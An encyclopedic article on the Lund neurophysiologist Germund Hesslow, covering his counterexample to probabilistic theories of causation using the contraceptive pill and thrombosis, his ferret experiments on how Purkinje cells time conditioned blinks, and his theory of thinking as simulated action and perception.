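# Germund Hesslow, neurophysiologist and theorist of thought

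## Hesslow's career at Lund and early work on causation

Germund Hesslow is a neurophysiologist at Lund University in Sweden. He has spent decades studying how the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, learns to time movements. He has also written philosophy: a three-page paper in 1976 on what it means for one thing to cause another, later papers on explanation in medicine, and a theory that thinking is simulated interaction with the environment.

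Readers from outside physiology have come to Hesslow's work mostly for his theory of thought. He holds that a brain able to perceive, act and learn associations needs no separate faculty in order to think. If so, a machine with the same abilities might have at least the beginnings of an inner life. The robot researchers Dan-Anders Jirenhed and Tom Ziemke worked with him on simple robots to explore how far that idea holds.

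### Education and posts

According to Verschure, in *Germund Hesslow on cerebellum and pavlovian conditioning*, the notes to a podcast interview, Hesslow came to physiology from Freudian psychology without planning to study the cerebellum. The quality of the research in the Lund laboratory attracted him more than its subject did. By chance, the discovery that Pavlovian conditioning takes place in the cerebellum then let him combine his interest in learning with the techniques he had picked up in the laboratory, and he worked on the problem for the next 25 years.

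Press reports credit him with doctorates in both philosophy and neurophysiology. CBN's *Swedish Professor Under Investigation for Telling Students 'Men and Women Are Biologically Different'* dates the neurophysiology doctorate to 1987, eleven years after the paper on causation. In 2002, when he published the best-known version of his theory of thought, he worked in Lund's Department of Physiological Sciences. By 2012 he was in the Department of Experimental Medical Science and also belonged to the Linnaeus Centre for Cognition, Communication and Learning, which brought the university's cognitive scientists together with researchers from other fields.

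Lund University's catalogue of his publications, *Germund Hesslow*, has 57 items. Nearly all the recent ones concern conditioning or the cerebellum, including a 2025 article on how alcohol impairs the learning and timing of conditioned blinks. The earlier ones are more varied and include a 2011 chapter on the "associative self-organizing map", a type of artificial neural network, and a 2012 chapter in Swedish on the brain and consciousness. In May 2017 he gave a talk, "Can we trust science?", at a Lund symposium on the credibility of research. The Royal Physiographic Society, a learned society in the city, published the proceedings as *Forskningens trovärdighet* (2018).

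In 2018 a medical student complained to the course leaders that Hesslow's lecture on heredity and environment treated environment as unimportant for behaviour and personality, served a personal political agenda, and described women, gay people and transgender people in ways unfit for the training of doctors. Hesslow replied in *Kommentarer till kritiska synpunkterna på min föreläsning om Arv och miljö*, dated 5 September 2018, that the lecture attributed about half of the variation in temperament to genes and half to environment, that discussing the causes of a trait implies no judgement of the people who have it, and that any agenda he had was to defend scientific standards. Lotte Billing, a university press officer, told The Christian Post for its article *Professor in Sweden Under Investigation for Teaching Biological Differences Between Men, Women* that Lund took both student feedback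 and academic freedom seriously and was investigating whether the lecture had been offensive.

### The contraceptive pill and the probability of a clot

The 1976 paper, "Two Notes on the Probabilistic Approach to Causality", appeared in the journal *Philosophy of Science*. In it, Hesslow argued against the American philosopher Patrick Suppes, whose book *A Probabilistic Theory of Causality* had come out in 1970.

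Suppes was trying to repair an old idea. David Hume had defined a cause as something that its effect invariably follows, and most causes fail that test. Smoking causes lung cancer, yet many smokers never develop it. A probabilistic theory of causation asks for less: a cause is an earlier event that makes its effect more probable. In symbols, where C is the candidate cause and E the effect, the condition is

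P(E | C) > P(E).

The left side is the probability of E given that C has happened, and the right side is the probability of E overall. As long as C is neither certain nor impossible, this is equivalent to comparing cases with C to cases without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* lists the advantages philosophers hoped to gain from this theory. It allows smoking to cause cancer even though some smokers never get it, and it allows for causation even if physics turns out to include events with no sufficient cause. It can also deal with misleading correlations. People with yellow-stained fingers get lung cancer more often than others, but the difference disappears when smokers are compared with smokers, so the theory doesn't count the stains as a cause.

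Hesslow's counterexample concerns contraceptive pills, which can cause thrombosis, the formation of clots in blood vessels. Pregnancy can also cause thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancy. Women on the pill could therefore have fewer clots than women off it, even though it causes clots in some of them.

Some invented numbers make the point easier to check. Suppose that half of the women who do not take the pill become pregnant, and that no woman who takes it does. Let the risk of a clot be 0.002 for a pregnant woman, 0.0005 for a woman on the pill, and 0.0001 for a woman who is neither pregnant nor on the pill. For two groups of 100,000 women the expected counts are these:

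| Invented figures | Pregnant | Clots among the pregnant | Clots among the rest | All clots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 women without the pill | 50,000 | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| 100,000 women on the pill | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The risk is 0.00105 without the pill and 0.0005 with it. Across both groups together it is 0.000775, so P(E | C) is smaller than P(E), and on Suppes's condition the pill does not cause thrombosis. But among women who are not pregnant, the pill multiplies the risk by five. Of the 50 clots among the pill-takers, about 10 would have happened anyway, at the rate for women who are neither pregnant nor on the pill. The pill caused the other 40 or so, even though it made thrombosis less probable overall.

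The result depends on how many women would conceive without the pill. With these risks, the pill lowers the overall rate of clots only if more than about 21 percent of non-users become pregnant. If non-users have another reliable contraceptive and only 5 percent become pregnant, their risk falls to 0.000195. The risk for pill users is then about two and a half times as high, and under Suppes's condition the pill is a cause again, although nothing about the drug or the blood has changed. It would be odd if the pill became a cause of clots just because condoms were available. The most damaging thing about the example, it seems to me, is that it shows the bare inequality mixing up what the pill does in the body with what its users would have done without it.

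According to Rosen (1978), in *In Defense of a Probabilistic Theory of Causality*, Hesslow's paper argues that Suppes's theory has two problems, both of which a deterministic theory avoids. The philosopher John Mackie, for example, had proposed that a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together suffice for the effect. On this view, if the pill, combined with a particular woman's blood chemistry and circulation, was enough to produce a clot, and the other conditions would not have been enough alone, then the pill caused her clot, regardless of how many other women avoided pregnancy.

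Anyone who insists on sufficient conditions has to suspend judgement on some of the best-supported causal claims in medicine. Nobody can list a set of conditions under which smoking is always followed by cancer, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mutations behind cancer may not be deterministic. Deborah Rosen, then at the University of New Orleans, disagreed with Hesslow. She argued that Suppes's calculus is free of both problems, and that the wider issues Hesslow had raised tend to favour a probabilistic conception of causes.

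### Comparing like with like

Most later defenders of the probabilistic approach gave up the bare inequality and tried to specify which groups to compare. Cartwright (1979) made an influential proposal in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*. Suppose smoking causes heart disease, but smokers also tend to exercise, and exercise protects the heart more than smoking harms it. Smokers as a whole may then have healthier hearts than non-smokers, even though smoking is harmful both among people who exercise and among those who do not. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

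Cartwright found the same pattern in an example by the philosopher Wesley Salmon. An experimenter picks at random either a piece of polonium, which has a 0.9 chance of setting off a large number of clicks in a Geiger counter, or a piece of uranium, which has a 0.1 chance. The overall chance is 0.5, so drawing the uranium lowers the probability of the clicks. If the clicks occur anyway, the uranium still caused them. Drawing it lowers their probability only because it rules out the polonium, which is more likely to produce them.

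Her remedy was to require that a cause raise the probability of its effect in every group of situations that are alike in all other causal factors. The obvious way of applying this to the pill works, because the fivefold increase appears when women who are not pregnant are compared with one another.

But the obvious approach, holding pregnancy fixed, breaks one of Cartwright's own rules, which forbids holding fixed anything that the cause itself brings about. There is a good reason for the rule. If smoking causes cancer by leaving tar in the lungs, then smoking may make no further difference among people with equal amounts of tar, and comparing them would hide its effect. But the pill is largely why women taking it are not pregnant. On a strict reading, the rule therefore forbids holding pregnancy fixed, and the pill again counts as preventing thrombosis.

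Cartwright conceded that the rule was too strong, since it excludes a factor even on occasions when something else produced it, but she kept it because she had no better one. One could instead hold fixed something the pill does not affect, such as whether a woman would conceive without it. In the invented population half the women would, and for them the pill cuts the risk of thrombosis from 0.002 to 0.0005. For the other half it raises the risk from 0.0001 to 0.0005. This comparison is fair, but it does not show that the pill causes thrombosis, because Cartwright requires an increase in every group. In a similar theory developed by the philosopher Ellery Eells, the pill would be a "mixed" cause, positive for some women and negative for others.

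### One pill, two effects

In *Of Humean Bondage*, Hitchcock (2003) thinks it is a mistake to look for a single verdict. The pill affects thrombosis by two routes, a protective one through pregnancy and a harmful one that bypasses it. Hitchcock compares them to component forces in Newtonian mechanics, which remain distinct even though they add up to a net force.

The invented figures can be split in this way. Without the pill, 100,000 women have 105 clots. If none of them became pregnant and nothing else changed, they would have 10, so the pill prevents 95 clots by preventing pregnancy. Its action on the body adds 40. Suppes's inequality reflects only the net effect, a drop of 55 clots from 105 to 50.

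Whether the pill's net effect or its harmful component matters depends on who is asking. Hitchcock imagines Carla, who is fertile and sexually active and refuses the pill because it causes thrombosis. She is reasoning badly, since she is more likely to get thrombosis without it, and the net effect is what matters for her decision. A manufacturer asked to make a safer pill could not reply that the present one already prevents thrombosis. The harmful component matters in that case, because chemists may be able to remove it and keep the contraception. Hitchcock adds that they had largely done so since Hesslow wrote.

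A controlled trial would not settle the dispute either. If researchers randomly assigned women in a population like the invented one to take the pill or not, they would find about half as many clots among those who took it. This would correctly measure the average effect, which would be useful to a health service. But it would not show that the drug itself promotes clotting unless the researchers also looked separately at women who had no chance of becoming pregnant.

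Hitchcock's account seems the best of these replies, though it rescues less of Suppes's theory than it may appear to. Probabilities can express the harm the pill does, provided one already has the causal knowledge that pregnancy lies on one of the routes and makes the comparison accordingly. The example still shows that causation cannot be defined by a simple inequality between probabilities, but it does not rule out the more modest project of relating causes to probabilities.

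Individual cases are harder. Hitchcock describes Betty, who takes the pill and develops a clot, and asks whether the clot developed because of the pill or despite it. He does not think that anything important depends on choosing one answer once the facts about both routes are known, but compensation may depend on it. In the invented population, the drug caused the clots of about 40 of the 50 women in Betty's position, but the figures do not show which 40. A deterministic theory at least implies that there is an answer for each woman, even if no doctor could find it.

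Hesslow's later philosophical papers stayed close to medicine. In "The Problem of Causal Selection" (1988), he asked why people single out one of an event's many conditions as "the" cause, and argued that the choice depends on what they compare the event with. In "Do We Need a Concept of Disease?" (1993), he argued that doctors can decide whom to treat without first settling who counts as diseased. Lund University's catalogue lists a 2012 chapter with the same title in French.

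## How the cerebellum learns to time a blink

Most of Hesslow's laboratory work concerns the blink. In eyeblink conditioning, an experimenter gives an animal a neutral signal, such as a tone, and then, after a fixed interval, a stimulus that makes it blink, such as a puff of air. After enough repetitions, the tone triggers a blink by itself. The lid closes furthest at about the time the puff is due, even when the experimenter leaves the puff out. If the training interval is longer, the learned blink comes later. The method works with intervals from about a tenth of a second to two seconds.

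The animal has therefore stored a duration as well as an association. Physiologists have known since the 1980s that damage to certain parts of the cerebellum abolishes or badly impairs this learning, but they have disagreed about which cells hold the memory and what changes in them. Hesslow worked on the problem at Lund with Dan-Anders Jirenhed, who had earlier done robot research with him, Fredrik Johansson and Anders Rasmussen. They concluded that a single Purkinje cell can learn an interval on its own. If they are right, the textbook explanation of learning as a change in the strength of connections between cells leaves out something important.

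### The circuit

A Purkinje cell is a large nerve cell that carries the output of the cerebellar cortex. It fires roughly 50 to 100 times a second without outside input. Its impulses inhibit cells in the deeper cerebellar nuclei, which send signals on towards the muscles.

The neutral signal reaches the Purkinje cell in two stages. Mossy fibres carry it into the cerebellum, where they excite granule cells, tiny cells that make up more than half of the brain's neurons. The granule cells send out parallel fibres, about 200,000 of which connect to each Purkinje cell. The signal from the stimulus to the eye arrives through the Purkinje cell's only climbing fibre, which comes from a part of the brainstem called the inferior olive. When the climbing fibre fires, it sets off a "complex spike" in the Purkinje cell, which looks quite different on a recording from the ordinary "simple spikes".

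Before training, the neutral signal has no effect on the Purkinje cell or makes it fire slightly faster. After training, the cell keeps firing for a short while after the signal begins, then stops. This pause releases the cells in the nuclei from inhibition, so they fire more and the eyelid closes. The timing of the blink therefore depends on when the pause comes.

### Watching one cell learn

To record a cell as it learns, an experimenter has to keep an electrode beside it for hours, and any movement of the tissue can end the recording. The Lund group used decerebrate ferrets. They anaesthetised each animal, removed part of the forebrain on one side, and cut through the brainstem above the cerebellum, which left the cerebellum and its inputs connected. They could then stop the anaesthetic. Animals in this state can still acquire conditioned blinks. The group paralysed the ferrets with curare,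 ventilated them artificially, suspended them by the spine with the head in a frame, and covered the surface of the cerebellum with gel. Some single-cell recordings lasted more than ten hours.

A paralysed ferret cannot blink, so the experimenters never saw the movement they were trying to explain and had to infer it from earlier work on animals that could move.

In 2007 Jirenhed, Hesslow and a colleague reported recordings from 23 Purkinje cells in 19 ferrets, all in the small area that controls the eyelid. They replaced the tone with electrical pulses to the skin of the forelimb or directly to the mossy fibres, and the puff with pulses to the skin around the eye, the inferior olive or the climbing fibres. They repeated the pairing every 15 seconds.

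The group followed ten of these cells while they learned an interval of 300 milliseconds. After 640 pairings, which take about two hours and 40 minutes, the signal cut their firing by half on average. The drop was about 15 percent in the first 100 milliseconds and 77 percent in the remaining 200. The change was more abrupt on single trials than in these averages, and a cell often stopped firing completely for 150 to 350 milliseconds.

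The experimenters could also undo the learning. In nine cells, they gave the signal alone or gave both stimuli at unrelated times. The average reduction in firing shrank from 58 to 9 percent over 640 trials. Four cells then went through a second round of pairing, and the pause often came back within a few trials. Conditioned blinks in whole animals disappear and return in the same way.

All 23 cells developed a pause, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the sample included only cells recorded for long enough to document a change in response. In 1994 Hesslow and another colleague had found pauses in fewer than a fifth of the cells in the same zone. The later explanation was that the stimulus used in 1994, a shock to the skin near the eye, might have activated the climbing fibres too weakly for fast learning.

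The timing of the pause varied with the training interval. In nine cells trained with a 200-millisecond interval, firing reached its lowest point 80 milliseconds after the signal began. With the 300-millisecond interval, it reached its lowest point after 180 milliseconds. In both cases this was 120 milliseconds before the eye stimulus was due, which leaves time for the command to travel to the eyelid. The pause could not have been a by-product of the blink, since the animals were not blinking.

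Jirenhed and Hesslow (2011), in *Learning Stimulus Intervals*, showed that the training interval determines when the pause ends, as well as when it starts and is deepest. A pause that ended whenever the signal did might be little evidence of learned timing.

### Network or cell

On the standard account, the timing comes from the network that feeds into the Purkinje cell. Suppose the interval is 300 milliseconds. Some granule cells are most active 50 milliseconds after the signal begins, others at 150 and others at 250. When the climbing fibre fires, it weakens the connections from the parallel fibres that have just been active, here the ones that peak at 250. Physiologists call this weakening long-term depression. The next time the signal comes, the Purkinje cell gets less excitation than usual late in the interval. Nearby interneurons, which the parallel fibres also excite, still inhibit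 it, so it pauses.

The Lund results fit this explanation badly, though it is elegant in needing only connections that change in strength. *Bidirectional plasticity of purkinje cells matches temporal features of learning* (2014), which Hesslow wrote with Jirenhed, Rasmussen, Johansson and others, starts from the fact that long-term depression is easiest to produce with short intervals, which are useless for teaching an animal to blink. In ferrets trained with intervals of 150 milliseconds or more, Purkinje cells reliably developed pauses in their firing. With 50 milliseconds, the signal made the cells fire more.

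The length of the signal turned out to matter very little. In *Time Course of Classically Conditioned Purkinje Cell Response is Determined by Initial* (2011), Jirenhed and Hesslow found that one or two impulses in the mossy fibres could be enough to trigger a full pause with normal timing. A defender of the network explanation could still answer that a brief impulse starts a whole sequence of granule cell activity.

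Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2014), in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, bypassed the granule cells by stimulating the parallel fibres directly with a uniform train of pulses. Each pulse excited the same fibres, so the input carried no information about elapsed time. The Purkinje cells still learned a correctly timed pause. According to the review *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements*, the pause was deepest about 75 milliseconds before the eye stimulus across different intervals. Blocking the inhibitory interneurons with a drug did not remove the pause.

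After training, the group varied the signal. A cell that had learned an interval of 150 milliseconds responded the same way to eight pulses lasting 17.5 milliseconds as to 81 pulses lasting 800 milliseconds. In Lund University's press release, *New learning mechanism for individual nerve cells*, Hesslow called the finding "a dramatic increase in the brain's learning capacity" and thought it likely that the same mechanism exists in other parts of the brain, though the experiments had looked only at cells that control the eyelid.

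The best objection to the 2014 experiment is that two feedback loops might have restored the changing pattern of input that the experimenters meant to remove. A pulse from the electrode can also travel backwards along a parallel fibre to the granule cell, and the Purkinje cell's output can feed back into the network.

Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues replied in *Absence of Parallel Fibre to Purkinje Cell LTD During Eyeblink Conditioning* (2018) with a new analysis of 12 of the 2014 cells, seven trained at 150 milliseconds and five at 200. They examined the first pulse of the signal, which arrives before any loop has had time to act. If training weakens the connections, that pulse should become less likely to make the Purkinje cell fire, but the probability was 0.42 before training and 0.41 after. For a pulse during the pause, the probability fell from 0.69 to 0.11. For a pulse 150 milliseconds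 after the eye stimulus was due, it went from 0.58 to 0.49, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The 12 cells varied a good deal, so a modest weakening could have gone unnoticed. The stronger argument is that removing excitation can bring a cell back to its resting rate, but only inhibition can push it below that rate, and the pause persisted when the group blocked the interneurons. The 2018 analysis doesn't entirely settle the question of timing, because loops that act after the first pulse could still affect when parallel fibres release their transmitter.

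### What could keep time inside a cell?

A cell that times its own response needs a way to record an interval and a way to wait before it acts. Earlier modellers had suggested that a substance such as calcium builds up inside the cell until it reaches a threshold, and that training adjusts how fast it rises. Johansson and Hesslow (2014) thought this unlikely in *Theoretical considerations for understanding a Purkinje cell timing mechanism*. A long, dense signal should make the substance build up faster than a short one would, yet the response stays the same. Lengthening the interval should also shift the pause gradually to its new time, but instead the old pause fades while a new one grows separately.

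They proposed that the cell contains a small stock of "timer units", molecules that each produce a response after a characteristic delay. Suppose there are three types, with peaks at 150, 250 and 350 milliseconds. When the signal begins, a "recorder" protein starts to change shape in a predictable order. Its shape when the climbing fibre fires determines which units the cell uses. An interval of 150 milliseconds selects only the fastest type, while 215 milliseconds selects a mixture of the two faster ones, with a combined peak at about 200. Three types can cover many intervals, much as three types of cone in the eye cover all the colours people see. Once the signal has started a unit, the unit runs its course regardless of further pulses.

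The theory allows one cell to learn two intervals at once. In 2017 Jirenhed, Rasmussen, Johansson and Hesslow reported that Purkinje cells trained alternately with a short and a long interval learn two pauses, with a burst of firing in between. Skilled movements such as piano playing need sequences of this kind. But the theory does not specify what the recorder or the timer units are made of, and so far it mainly describes what the chemistry would have to achieve.

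Researchers have found two candidates for the chemistry behind the learned pause. One is mGluR7, a receptor for the glutamate that parallel fibres release. It sets off chemical reactions inside a cell instead of opening a channel directly. In 2015 the group found that blocking mGluR7 suppressed the pause, whereas blocking the receptors for fast excitation did not. The other candidate is Kir3, a family of potassium channels that such reactions can open, making the cell less likely to fire.

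In *Kir3 channel blockade in the cerebellar cortex suppresses performance of classically conditioned*, Johansson and Hesslow (2020) recorded from 30 trained cells in 16 ferrets and injected tiny amounts of a Kir3 blocker next to 20 of the cells. The table shows the firing rate during the pause as a percentage of the cells' background rate.

| Concentration of blocker (micromolar) | Cells | Before injection | After injection |
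|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 11% | 47% |
| 25 | 10 | 9% | 58% |
| 200 | 4 | 2% | 59% |

The blocker hardly changed the cells' spontaneous firing, so it had not simply made them more excitable. Drugs against three other potassium channels did not affect the pause, though the group tested each on only three or four cells.

Kir3 channels therefore probably help to produce the pause. There is much less reason to think that they set its timing, because the blocker made the pause shallower without shifting it. Johansson and Hesslow point out that the drug blocks the channel from outside the cell and would not affect a timing mechanism inside it. That is a fair reply, but it also means that the experiment could not have detected such a mechanism. It is still unknown whether mGluR7 acts through Kir3. The drug may also have reached other types of cell. The group tested both molecules only in cells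 that had already learned, so the results do not show how a cell first stores an interval.

A more basic doubt is whether Purkinje cells have mGluR7 at all. Although Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues (2021) themselves model timing inside the cell in *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses of Purkinje*, they describe the receptor's presence on Purkinje cells as highly controversial and the evidence for it as indirect.

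### One long gap

Charles Gallistel, a memory researcher at Rutgers University, had argued for years that changes in the strength of connections cannot explain how brains store facts such as durations. He visited Lund in 2014 to study the group's work and later worked with the group on a new analysis of its recordings. The largest set of recordings came from 106 cells in 54 ferrets, trained with intervals from 150 to 450 milliseconds.

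Averages over many trials can make a sudden change look gradual, so Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram*, measured the pause on each trial. They found that it consists of a single, unusually long gap between two spikes. Firing does not slow down beforehand. The times at which the pause began and ended varied from trial to trial by a roughly constant fraction of their average. In symbols, the ratio

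σ / μ,

the standard deviation divided by the mean, stayed about the same whatever the training interval. People and animals make errors of this sort when they judge durations, so the match supports the view that the cell's memory is the one behind the behaviour. The start and end of the pause were almost uncorrelated, which suggests to Gallistel and colleagues that the cell consults its stored interval twice.

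They also describe the delay before the pause as proportional to the training interval, but their own data suggest the relationship is less exact. The typical delay was just under 20 milliseconds after training at 150 milliseconds and 40 after training at 200, so it roughly doubled when the interval grew by a third.

Gallistel and colleagues make their boldest claim about the speed of learning, based on a separate set of ten cells in which four seemed to pause after a single pairing. The researchers think this makes sense because a cell would need a legible record of the first interval to detect that the second was the same. But animals need at least about ten pairings before they blink, and some of the ferrets may have had a few pairings before the recording started. A tendency to pause that existed before any training would also produce much the same data.

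### Evidence from mice

The Lund group obtained nearly all of this evidence from one unusual preparation, which makes work in awake animals valuable. *Evolving Models of Pavlovian Conditioning* (ten Brinke, Boele and colleagues, 2015) reported recordings from awake mice in Rotterdam and confirmed that the drop in Purkinje cell firing predicts the conditioned blink. The activity of interneurons also predicted it, although the Lund group had found them unnecessary. The two results are compatible if a Purkinje cell can time a pause without interneurons but they normally contribute. Johansson and Hesslow accepted something like this in 2020, allowing that the network might help set the size of the response.

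More recent mouse experiments support the role of the pause but don't show where its timing comes from. In *Neural circuits encode prior knowledge of temporal statistics*, published in April 2026, researchers used light to make Purkinje cells fire when they would normally have paused. The learned blink vanished or became much weaker, but the reflex blink stayed intact. These results link the pause directly to behaviour, which experiments on paralysed ferrets could not do.

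*Climbing fibers provide essential instructive signals for associative learning* (2024) showed that mice learn to blink later when the interval goes from 200 to 400 milliseconds, even if the teaching stimulus is a flash of light that acts directly on the Purkinje cells. It attributes the timing to the set of parallel fibres active at the right moment, which is the standard explanation, but a clock inside the cell would predict the same shift.

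A mouse experiment from 2013 poses a problem for both theories. *Reevaluation of the role of parallel fiber synapses in delay eyeblink conditioning* describes mice that lacked a protein parallel fibres need to form normal connections with Purkinje cells. These mice could not learn the blink properly. An injection of the protein temporarily repaired the connections, and the mice learned. They kept the learned response when the connections deteriorated again, which is hard to explain if the memory consists of the strength of those connections. But a clock inside the Purkinje cell also needs parallel fibres to start it. Perhaps the damaged connections still carried enough of the signal, or part of the memory was by then elsewhere, such as in the cerebellar nuclei. The Lund recordings have not ruled out changes there.

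Hesslow has continued to publish on conditioning, including the 2025 article on alcohol. Rasmussen and Johansson, who both worked on the 2014 experiment, helped to write a systematic review, *Purkinje cells in eyeblink conditioning*. It agrees that Purkinje cells are central and that the field has moved away from explaining everything by long-term depression, but finds that the literature "does not support a single-mechanism account". Learned pauses, interneurons, the nuclei and feedback to the inferior olive may each contribute to different parts of the behaviour. The review leaves open whether Purkinje cells store the memory, time the response, regulate its expression, or coordinate all three within a larger system.

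## Thinking as simulated action and perception

Hesslow's simulation theory goes back to his 1994 essay "Will neuroscience explain consciousness?", published in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*. He later credited the essay with the idea that people think in words by preparing to speak and hearing the words before they make a sound, and with the claim that simulation is accompanied by an inner world. He published the best-known version of the theory in 2002 and reviewed the evidence again in 2012.

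*The current status of the simulation theory of cognition* (Hesslow, 2012) begins with the observation that nobody has found a part of the human brain that exists only for thinking. Some areas, such as the prefrontal cortex, are larger in people than in other mammals, but they do not seem to contain any new type of circuit. Hesslow concludes that thought must be the work of circuits that evolved to let animals move around and find food, shelter and mates. This leaves more explanations open than he suggests, since simulation is only one of many ways old circuits could take on new work.

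### Three assumptions and their history

Hesslow first assumes that the brain can simulate behaviour. Commands for an action start out general, near the front of the frontal lobes, and become more specific as they pass back through the premotor areas to the primary motor cortex, whose cells drive particular muscles. In a covert action, the signal travels part of this route without moving the body. Hesslow also assumes that the brain can simulate perception, so that imagining a face activates much the same sensory areas as seeing one. Finally, he assumes anticipation, a learned link through which preparing an action evokes the perception that would normally follow it.

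Hesslow presents his theory as a combination of old ideas. David Hume had already suggested that perceptions can be revived from within. The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain went further in *The Senses and the Intellect*. In the slides for a Lund lecture, *Internal Simulation as a Key to Cognitive Function*, Hesslow (2012) matches each of his assumptions to a passage from the 1868 edition of Bain's book. "Thinking is restrained speaking or acting", Bain wrote. He held that a remembered smell or sound occupies the same parts of the brain as the original, and that the associations between people's own actions and their effects are among the first they learn.

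Behaviourist psychologists later made covert action central to their account of thought. The idea lost favour after a 1947 experiment in which people paralysed by curare could still think. That result is a serious problem for the view that thinking requires tiny muscle movements, but not for Hesslow's version, in which the motor signal never has to leave the brain.

### From one step to a chain

Let capital letters stand for events in the world and small letters for activity in the brain. A situation S1 evokes sensory activity s1, which prepares a response r1. The animal carries out the response, R1, and this changes the situation to S2:

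S1 → s1 → r1 → R1 → S2 → s2 → r2 → R2

Someone in a hallway sees the kitchen door, pushes it, sees the kettle and reaches for it. If pushing the door regularly leads to the sight of the kettle, the brain can learn the connection. Preparing to push while looking at the door then evokes the sight of the kettle directly, and the steps outside the brain drop out:

s1 → r1 → s2 → r2 → s3 → …

Each simulated perception prompts the next covert action, and the chain can continue until something outside interrupts it. An animal capable of this can discover that a course of action ends badly without carrying it out.

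Hesslow insists that general commands can evoke perceptions, as well as the final, detailed command to the muscles. A person can imagine going to Paris and picture the Eiffel Tower without imagining the journey. People can also combine parts of past experiences in new ways. Hesslow had never flown an aeroplane, but he could imagine flying one because he had sat in front of instrument panels, pulled levers and looked out of aeroplane windows.

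This flexibility makes the theory more believable as an account of human thought, but also harder to test. Svensson and Ziemke's sympathetic review, *Making Sense of Embodiment* (2004), lists the level of detail at which simulation happens as an open question. Until someone answers it, researchers can interpret almost any frontal lobe activity during a mental task as a covert action. Hesslow claims only that simulation covers thinking "or at least some very important kinds of thinking".

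### Rats that avoided an arm where nothing had hurt them

Hesslow's favourite illustration is an experiment that the psychologists Edward Tolman and Henry Gleitman published in 1949. They let rats explore a T-shaped maze with food in a dark box at the end of the left arm and in a light box at the end of the right. They then put the rats in a separate dark chamber, similar to the left-hand box, and gave them electric shocks to the feet. Back in the maze, the rats went straight to the right-hand box and never entered the left arm.

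Simple reward learning can't explain this, because both turns had led to food and neither had led to a shock. Tolman believed that animals form a "cognitive map" of their surroundings. A rat with such a map could work out that the dark box was now a bad place and that the left arm led to it.

Hesslow thinks a simpler mechanism can explain the rat's behavior. At the junction, the rat sometimes begins to prepare a left turn. During its exploration, turning left led to the sight of the dark box, so the preparation now evokes that sight. The shocks have made the sight frightening, and the fear stops the rat before it turns. Preparing to turn right evokes the light box, which the rat does not fear. He explains some later experiments in the same way. Rats learned to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another, and experimenters then paired one of the rewards with a substance that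 made it aversive. The rats avoided the action that had produced that reward, although the action itself had never harmed them.

The maze experiment shows that rats do not need a map for this task, but not that they have no map. The rats had walked down both arms, so a map and a set of learned predictions lead to the same choice. A shortcut would be a better test. An animal that has learned that movement m1 at place a leads to b, and that m2 at b leads to c, can predict that m1 followed by m2 will take it to c, even if it has never made the two movements in a row. It cannot use these learned predictions to work out what lies across ground it has never covered, but it might be able to do so with a map.

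Hesslow cites a study of student nurses who found their way around a complicated hospital perfectly well but had formed no overall map of it after two years. He also points out that people can know a route in one direction but not in the other, which would be strange if they were using a mental map. He accepts that people sometimes use maps, but argues that a simpler mechanism can do much of what a map does. Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow explored this idea in a simulated robot in *Internal simulation of perception* (2005).

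He also extends the theory to memory. In a standard test, a monkey watches an experimenter hide food in one of two covered wells, waits behind a screen for several seconds and then chooses. Psychologists often explain its success by a temporary store in the prefrontal cortex. Hesslow suggests that the monkey keeps preparing to lift the correct cover, and that it "sees" the food for as long as it does so. Visual areas seem to take part in this kind of memory. Markkula (2015), in *Answering questions about consciousness by modeling perception as covert behavior*, describes a brain-scanning experiment in which a program that had learned to tell from activity in the visual cortex what a person was looking at could also tell what a person was only holding in mind. This fits Hesslow's account, though it doesn't show that a prepared action keeps the visual activity going.

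### Imagined hands, walks and mistakes

The evidence for covert action is good. In 1977 Ingvar and Philipsson measured blood flow in the brain while people moved a hand or imagined moving it. Activity rose towards the front of the frontal lobes in both cases, but in the primary motor cortex only when the hand really moved. The 2018 review *Human Consciousness* calls the quality of Ingvar's brain-imaging data questionable by present standards. This matters little for the main result, because many later studies with better scanners also found activity in premotor areas during imagined movement.

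The contrast in the primary motor cortex has held up less well. In one study Hesslow showed in his lecture, imagined movement activated the motor cortex about 30 percent as strongly as real movement. In another, researchers applied magnetic pulses to the motor cortex while people imagined bending or straightening an arm, and found that imagining a movement made the corresponding output cells easier to excite. A covert action may therefore be a weak version of the whole command rather than a command that stops at a fixed point.

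If thinking is simulated action, something has to keep the body still. Hesslow describes a patient with damage to the parietal cortex on both sides who, when asked only to imagine moving a hand, moved it without noticing. Svensson and Ziemke doubt that simulation theories yet explain what makes one action covert and another overt. In 2002 Hesslow drew on his own laboratory field to suggest that the cerebellum might learn to treat a simulated perception as a warning signal, as it does a tone in eyeblink conditioning, and block the action. He called this only an interesting possibility.

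Jean Decety and colleagues studied covert action by timing it. People walked blindfolded to targets at different distances, using a stopwatch to time themselves from when they set off to when they thought they had arrived. Later they imagined the same walks. The imagined times closely matched the real ones, and both increased with distance. But someone who knows roughly how long a walk takes could produce the same times without simulating it, and Hesslow regards such experiments as suggestive at best. Bodily reactions are harder to fake, and in another experiment by Decety's group, people who imagined exercising their legs showed increases in breathing and heart rate in proportion to the effort they imagined.

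Ronald Finke's experiments, published in 1979, bear most directly on Hesslow's own field. People who point at a target through prisms that shift their view sideways miss at first, but with repeated attempts the nervous system adjusts and the errors disappear. Finke found that people adapted even when they only imagined making the errors. Physiologists now think prism adaptation depends on the cerebellum, so imagined errors may cause learning there much as real ones do.

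For simulated perception, Hesslow relies mostly on brain scans. Seeing a face, a house or a chair produces slightly different patterns of activity, and the differences reappear when people imagine the same objects. Further evidence comes from patients with damage to the parietal cortex on one side, some of whom fail to notice anything in half of their visual field. Researchers asked such patients to imagine standing on one side of a familiar square and describe it. The patients mentioned only the buildings on their right. When they imagined standing on the opposite side, they described the buildings they had left out before.

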